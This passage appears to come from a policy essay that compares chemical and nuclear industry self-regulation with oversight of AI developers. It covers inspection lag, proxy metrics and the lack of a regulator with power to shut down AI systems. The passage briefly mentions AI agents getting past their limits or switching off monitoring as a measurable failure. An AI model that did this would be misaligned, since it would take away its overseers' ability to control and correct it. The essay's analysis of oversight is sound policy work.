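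AI also changes much faster. A nuclear reactor can run for decades, so an inspection every 24 months covers much the same machine. If an AI developer produced a new generation of models every four months, six generations would arrive between inspections. Research on oversight is also slow. King and Lenox published their results more than a decade after Responsible Care began, using data that ended in 1996. If legislators waited as long for a similar study of the White House Accord, they would get it in about 2037.

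The rarity of serious accidents also makes AI safety hard to measure. King and Lenox used routine emissions because serious chemical accidents were too rare to judge a single company by. AI researchers could likewise count how often agents get past their limits or switch off monitoring. But substitute measures can mislead. Responsible Care looks like a failure when judged by emissions, but partly successful in later research on accidents. A developer could similarly reduce the small failures that evaluators count without becoming less likely to cause a catastrophe.

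Bhopal killed thousands of people before the chemical industry wrote its code, and the industry then had years to revise it. With AI, a smaller accident would have to prompt the reforms, because nobody would be left to make them after extinction. Three Mile Island gives some reason for hope, because it killed nobody directly and still led the nuclear industry to change how it ran its plants. But the NRC already had the power to close a reactor then, and no American agency had a comparable safety power over AI models in December 2026.
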